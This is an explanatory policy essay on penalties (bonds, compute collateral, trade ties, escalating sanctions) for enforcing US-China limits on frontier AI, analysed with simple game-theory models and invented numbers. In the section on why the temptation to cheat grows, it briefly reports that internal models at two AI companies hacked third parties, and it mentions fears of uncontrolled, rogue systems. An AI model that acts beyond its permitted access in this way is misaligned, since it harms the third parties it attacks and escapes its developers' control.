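# Bonds, collateral, interdependence and escalating sanctions as penalties in international AI agreements

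## Why might a penalty that deters today stop deterring as AI advances?

States that agree to limit how they build or use advanced AI could attach a penalty for cheating, such as money that a cheater forfeits or sanctions that grow until the cheating stops. The penalty may stop deterring as AI advances, because the gain from cheating may keep growing after negotiators have set it. No international agreement in force today caps frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, but some proposals would. One of them, *AI 2040: Plan A*, urges the United States and China to pause frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

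If two rival states agree to stop training AI systems above a certain size, both gain while both comply, since each faces less danger from the other's systems and from an accident with its own. But either could gain more by secretly continuing while the other stops. Breaking an agreement to gain from the other side's continued compliance is called defection, and the temptation to defect, written G, is how much more a state gains by defecting than by complying. A state that expects its rival to cheat also has reason to cheat first, or never to sign. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making a version of this argument on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

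Two companies can rely on a court to enforce a contract between them, but states have no real equivalent. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only when the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and if the loser ignores the judgment, the winner's recourse is the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. An agreement between those two therefore lasts only if each government finds it worth keeping at every date. Suppose both can foresee that one of them will want to leave in the fifth year. The other then has little reason to stay through the fourth, so it plans to leave earlier, and its rival, expecting this, plans to leave earlier still.

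With no court to compel it, a state stays in an agreement mostly because of what it expects to gain later. The shadow of the future, written L, is the value of the future cooperation that a defector stands to lose. How much this loss matters to a state depends on its patience. Economists express patience as a discount factor, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to a benefit one period later compared with the same benefit now. With a discount factor of 0.9 and periods of a year, a benefit of 100 next year counts as 90 today, and the same benefit ten years off counts as about 35. A government in a crisis may use a much lower factor.

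Where L is too small to outweigh G, a credible penalty can make up the difference. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe its maker will uphold. In game theory, adversaries have grounds to believe a commitment or threat only if carrying it out would be rational when the time comes. If a sanction would ruin the punisher's own exporters, a potential defector may reasonably guess that it will never be imposed.

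The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on rivals and keep that position. Researchers dispute whether AI could ever give a state such a lead, but if a government sees even a modest chance of gaining one, that adds a good deal to G.

### Four designs

A bond is something of value that a state commits in advance and loses if it breaks the agreement. For instance, each government might place $100 billion of its foreign reserves with a bank in a neutral country. Under written rules, the bank would return the money when the agreement ends, but a government would forfeit its share if inspectors confirmed that it had violated the agreement. When a third party holds the bond like this, the arrangement is called an escrow.

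Compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run AI systems, could serve as collateral, an asset that the other side or a third party can seize, disable or destroy if a state defects. For example, a state might put a large share of its newest data centers in a third country whose government could cut the power. This is appealing because a defector would lose the compute it needs to profit from defecting.

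Economic interdependence requires no deposit, because the stake is existing trade. For example, Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licences that Washington could withdraw. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described the H200 as the most advanced chip that China could buy this way, but he also spoke of "a paucity of orders" as China builds up its own chip industry. So even this trade tie may be weakening.

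Escalating sanctions start small and rise on a schedule until the violation ends. For example, a tariff might go up by ten percentage points each month. A related device is the snapback, under which suspended sanctions return by default. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

These penalties differ in when the cheater loses something. A state that posts a bond or places its hardware abroad gives up control of those assets before anyone has cheated. Sanctions and trade cutoffs come afterwards, so the injured state must choose to punish when doing so also harms it and the defector may already be stronger. An automatic schedule of sanctions is meant to remove that choice, but a government can often find a way to suspend a schedule it helped write.

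Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their reasoning applies fairly well to penalties in AI agreements, because in both cases a rival wants to know whether a promise will hold when breaking it would be most advantageous. They see little use in sunk costs, which a state pays whatever it does later. An aggressive state would willingly pay for an expensive gesture of goodwill, wait, and then break its promise, since the money is gone either way. A deposit that the state recovers only by keeping its promise gives it a reason to comply. They therefore count escrow among the more promising mechanisms, but concede that it is well outside the usual policy tools and that even a substantial deposit may be too small.

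### Why a fixed penalty falls behind

Suppose that each state posts a bond of $100 billion and would gain $30 billion by defecting today. Leaving L aside, the bond deters defection. If the gain doubles every year, it reaches $60 billion after one year and $120 billion after two, at which point the same bond no longer deters. A $200 billion bond would have worked for one more year. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Patell and Guest call it the power shift problem: a commitment has to work in a future where one side has become far more powerful, and incentives that seem substantial now may not be substantial then.

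There are several reasons to expect G to rise. One is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a small lead may compound into a large one, and a secret head start of a few months would be worth more when progress is fast. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that a leading AI company says this process has already begun. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third parties, and that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have since signed an open letter warning that development may accelerate beyond human control. A state that wanted to break into other organizations' computers would presumably be interested in a system that can do so without instructions.

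Commercial value also raises G. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that leading US technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. This spending is not the same as G, but it gives a rough idea of the scale, because companies invest such sums only if they expect to earn back more. Washington and Beijing have been negotiating mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A violator punished only by losing those cuts would forfeit some fraction of $30 billion, which looks small beside the investment already under way.

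Military value is harder to quantify. The US Defense Department's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million. Patell and Guest cite this figure as a sign of interest, but it is tiny by the industry's standards. A government might hope for far more from much stronger systems, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and better influence operations than anyone has yet managed. How the US government already treats the strongest models is probably better evidence of their military value than its contracts are. The Center for American Progress reports that in 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and took them off the market for weeks.

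The penalty may also weaken while G rises. Patell and Guest point out that if powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that are very large by today's standards could come to look trivial, so a bond fixed in dollars would deter less even if G stayed the same. L can shrink as well. States hold one another to account through repeated dealings, and a state that expects to outgrow the international system has less to fear from future dealings. Patell and Guest think the loss of reputation would always matter somewhat, since ruling over hostile neighbours is worse than prospering among friendly ones, but they doubt it would be enough to deter a violation.

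They also raise the type shift problem. Governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them, perhaps more so as dominance comes within reach. A cabinet may post a $100 billion bond fully intending to comply, but the cabinet in office three years later may consider losing that money a fair price for breaking the agreement.

G may not climb steadily, however. The same incidents that show how capable the models have become also show that their developers do not fully control them, and a lead in uncontrolled systems is worth less. The Center for American Progress bases its case for talks on this risk. It argues that the Chinese leadership can negotiate without trusting Washington, because a rogue system that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's own hold on power. If leaders on both sides came to believe they faced such a threat, G could fall even as capability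 rose. But that belief would have to be firm and survive the discovery of better methods of control, which would make defecting attractive again.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two states whose agreement would matter most, are talking about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. Their first official dialogue was in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described that affirmation as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments, and noted that the Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

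The United States and China resumed talks in 2026. In September they held an AI dialogue during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold further exchanges about risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

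Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This is the closest they have come to a new rule so far, but it is a weak one. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and neither government has explained how it will work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department had already tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November. Once Washington imposes restrictions as part of the ordinary rivalry, it can no longer hold them in reserve as a penalty for a violation.

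The White House accord of 29 September 2026 binds no foreign state. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), classes the commitments as voluntary but expects that such promises can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

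Policy since the accord has leaned toward inducement. In October Trump's AI task force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report security incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reports that in November the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability for such incidents for twelve months to encourage reporting, citing an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, is still working with the signatories on common standards.

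Published accounts of the US-China understandings mention no deposit, collateral or sanction for a breach, and no AI agreement between states appears to include one. A government that broke its word today would risk its reputation and some goodwill in the trade talks. Evidence on how stronger penalties might work therefore has to come from theory, proposals and other fields in which states have put something of value at risk.

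## How large must a penalty be, and how fast must it grow?

A penalty deters a government from cheating when the government expects to lose at least as much as it would gain. The usual way to calculate this comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the probability of catching and convicting an offender and the size of the punishment as separate public choices. An offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the two multiplied together, so a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 100 deters as much as a certain fine of 10.

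In an AI agreement, let p be the chance that the other side detects a defection and makes the defector pay for it. A state that defects gains G. With probability p it also loses L, the value of future cooperation, and its bond B. With probability 1 − p it loses neither. Its expected loss is therefore p(L + B), and it has no reason to defect as long as

G ≤ p(L + B)

Dividing both sides by p and moving L across gives the smallest bond that works:

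B ≥ G/p − L

This condition does not depend on how much a violation harms the other side. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make the same point about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* To deter a violation, a punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it could gain. Whether the punishment matches the injury is a question of fairness and does not affect deterrence. Negotiators setting a bond would therefore need to estimate the violator's potential gain rather than the damages.

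The condition also assumes that a defector keeps its gain but can't use it to escape the penalty, though a state that has won a decisive advantage may be able to.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agreement is worth 1 to each state this year and this benefit grows by 10% a year. With a discount factor of about 0.81, next year's benefit of 1.1 is worth 0.89 today, and the following year's 1.21 is worth 0.79. Each later year is worth about eight-ninths as much as the one before, so the benefits from next year onward add up to 8. L is therefore 8 in year 0, and it also grows by 10% a year. Let G start at 10 and double every year, and let p be 0.8.

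| Year | G | G/p | L | Smallest bond that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 9.7 | 40.3 |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | 10.6 | 89.4 |

A fixed bond of 20 is well above the 4.5 needed in year 0. It is still large enough in year 1 but too small in year 2.

Over the three years G grows eightfold, but the bond has to grow almost twentyfold, because L covers 8 of the 12.5 at the start and only a small share by the end. So even a bond that grew at the same rate as G could be too small. If it started at 4.5 and doubled each year, it would be 9 in year 1, when the states need 16.2. A safer rule is to set the bond at G/p and ignore L. The states would post too much in the early years, but a bond that starts at 12.5 and doubles each year is never too small in this example.

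Becker's two variables can stand in for each other here, at a changing rate. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces the necessary bond by 1.4 in year 0 and by 11.1 in year 3, so good inspection becomes more valuable as AI advances. If p were only 0.4, the states would need a bond of about 189 in year 3. (They could also raise p by accepting weaker evidence, at the price of more false alarms.)

Using one p for both losses is a simplification. An injured state can stop cooperating on suspicion alone, whereas a bank holding a bond will probably want proof. If the defector has an 80% chance of losing L but only a 50% chance of losing the bond, the bond required in year 0 rises from 4.5 to 7.2.

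### Growth is harmless if both sides of the scale grow

If G grows by 10% a year instead of doubling, the necessary bond also grows by 10% a year, from 4.5 to about 6 in year 3, and the fixed bond of 20 lasts through year 15. If L had started at 12.5 or more, the states would never need a bond.

Growth can even help. L is 8 in the example partly because both states expect the agreement to become more valuable. If they expected its benefit to stay at 1 a year, L would be about 4.2, and with 20% expected growth it would be 32. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) gets a similar result from a model in which one party decides, period by period, how much to entrust to another. The gains from betrayal and cooperation both scale with that amount, so raising all the stakes together doesn't change the choice between them, but the prospect of larger stakes later makes honesty now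 more attractive.

The need for a bond therefore depends on whether G grows faster than L. If the benefit grows by 20% and G still doubles, the states need no bond in years 0 and 1, but they need a bond of 3.9 in year 2 and 44.7 in year 3.

Cartels face a version of this problem, since firms that secretly agree to keep prices high can't ask a court to enforce the deal. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) argue in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* that cartels are hardest to sustain when demand is high. Their earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), gives the details. If five firms share a market equally, one of them can cut its price slightly, take all the customers and earn nearly five times its usual profit. The punishment is a permanent price war that eliminates its future profits. A boom increases the immediate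 gain from cheating but not the punishment, because the model treats each year's demand as independent of the last, so expected future profits stay the same. If the boom is strong enough, cheating becomes profitable, and the cartel has to lower its price to reduce the gain from cheating.

Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their theory among American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and the cement industry. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later test on US manufacturing, was less favourable. It found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions, although profit margins in high-margin industries did move in the direction the theory predicts. The logic seems sound, but how often it determines what firms do is unclear.

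AI differs from this model because nobody expects the boom to pass. An agreement to limit AI is beneficial mostly because it avoids a danger, and that danger might grow as fast as the technology, in which case L would keep up with G. But L would fall behind if governments came to think they could control the danger.

### A foreseen failure arrives early

The table overstates how long the agreement lasts with a fixed bond of 20. Because both governments can foresee the failure in year 2, L in year 1 is 0 rather than 8.8. The bond would then have to be 25, so the agreement fails in year 1 instead.

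Without L, the states would need a penalty of 12.5 in year 0, so the bond of 20 is large enough to stop the unravelling in that year. But this works only if the states get their deposits back under the terms before year 1, because a state that expects to forfeit its deposit in year 1 anyway loses little by forfeiting it in year 0.

A schedule that requires only the minimum each year is even more fragile. Suppose everyone knows that neither state will ever post more than 60. The schedule breaks down in year 3, when it requires 89.4. L therefore disappears in year 2, when the states have posted 40.3 but now need 50. For the same reason, it disappears in year 1 (16.2 posted, 25 needed) and year 0 (4.5 posted, 12.5 needed), so the agreement never starts. If both states had posted the full 60 on the first day, to be returned at the end of year 2, the bond alone would have outweighed the temptation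 in all three years.

Cooperation between real players doesn't unravel this neatly. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, cite a 1982 result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues that cooperation can survive for a time in a game with a known last round if each player thinks the other might be committed to responding in kind. Governments also won't know when the agreement will fail. If they think there is a 20% chance each year that it collapses before the next, deterrence weakens seriously but doesn't disappear. L in year 0 falls from 8 to about 2.5, which raises the necessary bond from 4.5 to 10.

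### Tying the bond to something that moves

The obvious remedy is to write a rule into the agreement that increases the bond over time. Ideally the bond would grow with G, but nobody can observe G, so negotiators would have to tie the bond to a proxy, such as the calendar, GDP, AI revenue or installed compute. To compare these four, let the bond start at 12.5, the value of G/p in year 0.

A calendar rule might double the bond every January. Neither side can manipulate the date, and both know years ahead how much they will have to post. But negotiators have to guess the growth of G in advance. If G triples each year instead of doubling, the states need a bond of about 103 in year 2, and the calendar rule requires only 50. If progress stalls, they post far more than they need, and one of them will probably ask to renegotiate.

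Indexing the bond to GDP would address the previous section's worry that a fixed dollar sum could look trivial in a much richer world, but GDP is otherwise a poor guide to G. If the economy grew 5% a year, the bond would rise from 12.5 to only 14.5 by year 3, when 89.4 would be required. AI might eventually make GDP grow much faster, but only after firms have put it to use, and a state could gain a military advantage well before that.

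AI revenue is more closely tied to the technology, but it measures what customers pay for released systems, and a defector would most want a system it keeps secret. Price competition can also hold revenue down while capabilities rise. If the agreement delays new products, revenue may flatten just when breaking the agreement becomes most attractive.

Installed compute is probably the best of the four, because inspectors can count chips and because compute limits what a state can train. But it misses improvements in algorithms, which let the same chips do more. If chip stocks grow by 40% a year and better algorithms supply the rest of the doubling in G, the bond rises from 12.5 to 17.5 in year 1, which is enough, and to 24.5 in year 2, which isn't. It therefore fails in the same year as the fixed bond of 20 in the table. If the agreement freezes the number of chips, the index stops rising while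 algorithms keep improving. The index also leaves out hidden chips, which matter most for a secret violation.

Any index relies on statistics that are published late. If G doubles every year, a year-old figure understates it by half, and a six-month-old figure by about 30%. Negotiators could correct for this with a multiplier. They could also use the highest of several indices and set a floor that rises on a calendar schedule, so that the bond would keep growing even if one index stopped rising.

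Timing is also a problem, because each increase gives a state a natural moment to leave. Suppose each state has put up 16.2 and must raise this to 40.3 at the start of year 2. A state that refuses is certain to lose about 26 (its 16.2 plus an L of 9.7), because everyone can see the refusal. By then G is 40. The state would probably gain less than that, because its refusal would warn the other side, which would resume its own training, but it might still gain more than 26. It is therefore safer to make each top-up due a year before the states need it.

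### What a state can afford to lose

A state can't forfeit more than it can post, so any rule for raising the bond eventually reaches a limit. If G keeps doubling every year, the bond would have to be about a thousand times larger in ten years to keep up.

A state might refuse to post more long before it runs out of money. Suppose funds in escrow earn two percentage points a year less than the state could earn elsewhere. The bond of 89.4 in year 3 then costs about 1.8 a year to hold, while the agreement yields only 1.3, so even a government that intended to comply would rather have no agreement. Paying market interest on the deposit would reduce this cost, but the government would still find it hard to explain to voters or party colleagues why so much of the nation's money is out of reach.

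Once the bond reaches its ceiling, the injured side could threaten something worse than the end of cooperation, such as a joint trade embargo. The size of this extra penalty depends on what that side can credibly threaten. According to *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), the economist Dilip Abreu called the severity of credible punishments the fundamental determinant of how far collusion can go.

Severe punishments usually hurt the punisher as well. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, addresses this problem by treating a failure to punish as an offence in its own right. His strategies specify what everyone does when nobody has cheated, what follows any deviation from that, and what follows a deviation from the punishment. In an AI agreement with many members, a country that went on selling chips to a violator would forfeit its own bond. With only two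 members, there is no third country to punish a failure to punish, but a two-phase punishment can still work. Both states go through a short period that is bad for both, and they return to cooperation only if both have carried out the punishment.

Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) extend this to games in which conditions change over time and players can pay each other, which is a closer match to AI. They show that players can sustain any sustainable outcome with a fairly simple version of this stick-and-carrot scheme. But a state accepts a fine or endures an embargo only because it wants the cooperation that follows. If that cooperation is worth little compared with G, even the harshest punishment that depends on it is small compared with G. A bond avoids this weakness because the state has already handed over the money.

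The punishment needed to deter cheating also depends on how much states have promised. Downs and colleagues measure the depth of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries with 100% tariffs agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the benefit of the treaty rises, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. With a discount factor of 0.95, suspending the treaty for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut. The deepest cut they can sustain is about 37%, which requires ending the treaty permanently after any violation.

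Downs and colleagues were arguing against scholars they call the managerial school, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars concluded that violations usually come from ambiguous terms or a lack of administrative capacity, and that help and consultation work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues accept the observation but suspect a selection effect, in which compliance is high because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. For example, the interim agreement on strategic arms of the early 1970s froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number that the United States and the Soviet Union already had or were building. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, however,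 governments also made retaliation against violators more automatic. The naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War was ambitious but had weak enforcement, and it was violated repeatedly, including deliberately and often secretly by Japan.

The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic warheads by 40% are awkward cases for this view, because they were deep and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so the cuts may not have really departed from what Moscow would have done anyway. That may be right, but their argument then depends heavily on guesses about what would have happened without a treaty. Still, a pause in frontier AI research would be a very deep agreement by their measure, since both states are now doing the opposite. A channel for reporting incidents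 is shallow and probably needs no bond.

### Limiting the temptation instead

If the penalty can't keep growing, the states can try to keep G small. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) examines partners who don't know whether they can trust each other and who jointly decide how much is at stake. In the equilibria that serve them best, the stakes generally start low and rise over time. Partners who would betray each other reveal themselves early, when betrayal does little damage. Two trustworthy partners can always come to cooperate this way, however pessimistic they were at first.

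For AI, this might mean that the United States and China begin by exchanging safety test results, then let inspectors into a few data centers, and agree to cap training runs only after some years of good behaviour. G would be small at each step, so a small bond would cover it.

Hua and Watson point out that if stakes rise quickly, an untrustworthy partner will behave well until it can gain more by cheating. If they rise slowly, it reveals itself sooner, but honest partners spend longer in a relationship that is worth little to them. Kartal and colleagues measured this drawback in an experiment in which a sender chose how far to trust a receiver. In the basic version, a sender who trusted nobody got 24 points. Low trust brought 32 if the receiver was honest and 20 if not, while high trust brought 56 or nothing. Other versions changed the payoffs and the share of untrustworthy receivers. Offering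 low and medium trust raised the players' combined earnings in only one of four comparisons, where some receivers were programmed always to cheat and senders gained relatively little from trusting. In the other three it made no difference or lowered earnings, because most senders would have risked full trust if they had no smaller option. Starting small therefore suits rivals with strong grounds for suspicion, such as the United States and China.

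Watson's model also fits AI badly because his partners control the stakes, starting small and raising them later. In AI, the technology raises the stakes whether or not the two governments agree to anything new. Suppose the states in the example have a fixed bond of 20 and can loosen their agreement so that both G and L shrink in proportion. To keep cheating unprofitable, they would have to loosen it to about half its original strength in year 2 and about a fifth in year 3. Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel likewise reduces the gain from cheating by cutting its price in a boom. For AI, loosening would mean letting both states train larger systems openly, so that a secret program gained less of a lead. This would preserve the agreement but sacrifice much of its purpose.

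Early good behaviour would also be weaker evidence of honesty than it is in Watson's model. With a discount factor of 0.81, a government that plans to cheat does better by waiting another year whenever G is growing by more than about 24% a year, if the chance of getting caught and the penalty stay the same. In the example G grows by 100%, so a government waiting for a larger gain would comply in years 0 and 1, as an honest one would, and inspectors could not tell them apart.

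## Can any penalty reach a state that has won a decisive advantage?

The conditions so far assume that a state pays once the other side has caught it. But a defector with a decisive strategic advantage might take its deposit back by force, or threaten any country that joined in sanctions. Let q be the chance that a caught defector still wins and escapes payment. It then loses L and B only if the other side catches it and it fails to escape, which happens with probability p(1 − q). The smallest bond that deters becomes

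B ≥ G/(p(1 − q)) − L

In the running example, p = 0.8. G rises from 10 in year 0 to 80 in year 3, and L rises from 8 to 10.6.

| q | Smallest bond in year 0 | Smallest bond in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 89.4 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 189.4 |
| 0.9 | 117 | 989.4 |
| 1 | no bond is enough | no bond is enough |

The bond rises slowly at first and then very fast as q increases. Raising q from 0 to 0.5 adds 12.5 to the year 0 figure, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 125. If q is 1, no finite bond deters, because the defector never pays it.

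The chance of escape will probably rise with G, because a system that makes cheating more profitable may also make the cheater harder to punish. If q rose from 0 in year 0 to 0.5 in year 3, the bond would have to grow about 42-fold, compared with almost 20-fold if q stayed at 0.

### Penalties that remove the prize

These are all punitive penalties, which take something from the defector but leave the prize within reach. A disabling penalty also stops the defection from succeeding. For example, if the other members could cut the power to a secret training run, the defector would lose its bond and never get the system it cheated to build. Suppose that timely detection always removes the prize in this way. The defector then gains G only if it escapes notice, with probability 1 − p, and the condition becomes

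B ≥ G(1 − p)/p − L

In year 3 the states need a bond of about 9.4 instead of 89.4. The bond falls by 80, the whole of G, because a defector that is caught no longer gets a prize that offsets its losses. In years 0 and 1 the states need no bond.

With p at 0.8, the bond still has to grow to 28 in year 4 and 67 in year 5, so a disabling penalty gains the states a little over two years. If p were 0.95, they would need no bond until year 5, and at 0.99 none until year 8. They can stop raising the bond only as p approaches 1. A punitive penalty, by contrast, has to be large even when detection is certain (at least 69.4 in year 3).

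Detection helps here only if it comes within the response window, the time between the start of a defection and the point when a response can no longer undo it. Suppose inspectors catch 40% of violations in time and another 40% too late, when the other side can still seize the bond but can't take away the prize. The states would then need a bond of 49.4 in year 3.

A disabling penalty also does little if the defector can usually defeat it. With q at 0.9 in year 0, it works against only 8% of defections, and the states need a bond of 107, compared with 117 for a purely punitive penalty. Its main attraction is that it can act early, before the defector is strong enough to resist, so q should be lower.

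Military strategists make a similar distinction between denial and punishment. Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies it to attacks on AI projects, separating measures that make an attack unlikely to succeed from threats to retaliate afterwards. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, and Mueller warns that this may be unclear after sabotage or a cyberattack. A disabling penalty may need less proof than a forfeiture, because the other side can restore the power if its suspicion proves wrong.

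### A promise not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest examine what happens when a disabling response is no longer available. In their game, state A is on course to win a decisive advantage over state B. A may be restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first sends a signal of restraint, whose cost is m. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B holds back, A wins its advantage and decides whether to use it against B. An aggressive A would gain V_D from doing so and a restrained A would gain nothing, while B would lose V_B, which is more than c. If A leaves B alone, both sides get zero, apart from any signalling cost A has already incurred.

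Suppose each side would lose 30 in a war, and that if A became dominant, an aggressive A would gain 100 and B would lose 200 (these numbers are invented). One kind of signal ties A's hands, meaning that A loses m only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive A would then net 100 − m by breaking the promise and zero by keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least 100. In general, tied hands restrain an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance. When it is, both types of A make the promise and keep it, so B doesn't attack even though it can't tell which type it faces.

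Sunk costs do much worse, because A pays m either way and an aggressive A still prefers dominance. Even paying a high price would not prove restraint. A restrained A would pay at most 30, the cost of the war it avoids, whereas an aggressive A would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of dominance. Any price high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one. The same is true of costs that A must pay later regardless of its behaviour.

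Tied hands can reveal A's type in one case. An aggressive A may fear that B will catch up if A doesn't use its advantage, and may consider that worse than fighting now. If m is also at least 130, an aggressive A won't make the promise. B can then identify the aggressor, but only because the aggressor prefers war.

The power shift problem enters the model through V_D, which may be far larger than any cost A can take on today. The type shift problem enters as a chance that a restrained A becomes aggressive after making its promise. B holds back only if this chance, multiplied by its loss of 200, is no more than the 30 that war would cost, so the chance must be at most 15%, or c/V_B in general. If B came to think it would lose 600, the limit would fall to 5%, and the risk from a single change of government might exceed that. In the model, however, an m of 100 or more solves this problem too,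 because it restrains even an aggressive A. A change of type is dangerous mainly when the penalty is smaller and B is relying partly on A's good intentions.

The model also assumes that a dominant A pays m. If A could escape payment half the time, m would have to be 200 rather than 100. Patell and Guest note this danger in discussing escrow, since a state with powerful AI might seize back its deposit.

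Their model is about using an advantage already won, which differs from breaking a limit on development. A state that starts a forbidden training run is probably still about as strong as its rival, so the rival has time to respond and q may be well below 1. But p is probably lower, because a training run may go unnoticed, while an attack on another country is hard to hide.

### Promises from a state that is growing stronger

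The preventive war in this model comes from older work on why states fight. War is destructive, so some peaceful division of what is in dispute would always leave both sides better off than fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power can prevent such a division because the state gaining power cannot commit to honouring it.

In a simple version with invented numbers, two states have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war now would settle both years but destroy 20% of the total, leaving 160. The stronger state would win with probability 0.8, so it can expect 128 from fighting and its rival can expect 32. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 130 and 70, which would require the rival to hand over all 100 this year and 30 next year.

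By next year, however, the rival will have overtaken it. The state would then have only a 0.2 probability of winning a war and could expect just 16 from fighting, so the rival has no reason to give it more than 16. Even if it received all of this year's 100, its total would be 116, which is less than the 128 it can expect from attacking now, so it attacks. If power shifted more slowly and its probability of winning next year were still 0.5, it could expect 40 then and 140 in all, and it would have no reason to attack.

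The states in this example know everything about each other's strength and aims, so better inspection would not prevent the war. Powell makes this point about Britain in 1939. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's ambitions for much of the 1930s, but as they learned more, they became more convinced that they would rather fight than satisfy him.

A bond could prevent the war in the example. The rising state gains 14 by paying 16 next year instead of 30, so it could make its promise credible by posting slightly more than 14 now, which it would forfeit if it paid less than 30. But if it will be strong enough next year to take the deposit back, the bond no longer makes the promise credible. Powell concludes that after a large enough and fast enough shift in power, the once-weak side is certain to want to renege. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes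 the same predicament, in which both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that it won't bind the rising state once it is dominant.

Powell also describes how war can start for a different reason, when a state finds that deterring an attack year after year costs more than it expects to lose by fighting once to remove the threat. A penalty in an AI agreement can likewise be large enough to deter and still fail, if maintaining it costs so much that a government would rather sabotage its rival's data centers than keep paying.

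### How much does exclusion cost?

A defector may be able to replace some of the cooperation it loses, which would make L smaller. Economists have studied this problem in lending to governments, which creditors can't easily take to court. One explanation for why governments repay is that they would lose access to future loans if they defaulted. *Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) shows that under fairly general conditions this threat can't be enough to support lending to small countries, so creditors also need direct sanctions.

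Suppose a country borrows after bad harvests and owes 50 after a good one. If it defaults in the good year, it keeps the 50 and can spend some of it on foreign assets, or on insurance that pays out when the harvest fails. It then no longer needs loans to get through bad years, so being refused new ones does not hurt it. Lenders foresee this, so they don't lend. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, a companion paper, points out that fear of a bad reputation would deter default only if nobody sold stocks, bonds or insurance to a country in default. Apart from the banks holding the bad debts, foreign institutions have little reason to turn away a customer that pays cash up front.

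A state that defects from an AI agreement may be in a similar position. If the other members stop sharing safety research with it, it can have its more capable systems do that research. If they stop selling it chips, those systems may help it design its own. In the extreme case, L is 0 and the year 0 bond rises from 4.5 to 12.5, even if the defector can't escape paying it.

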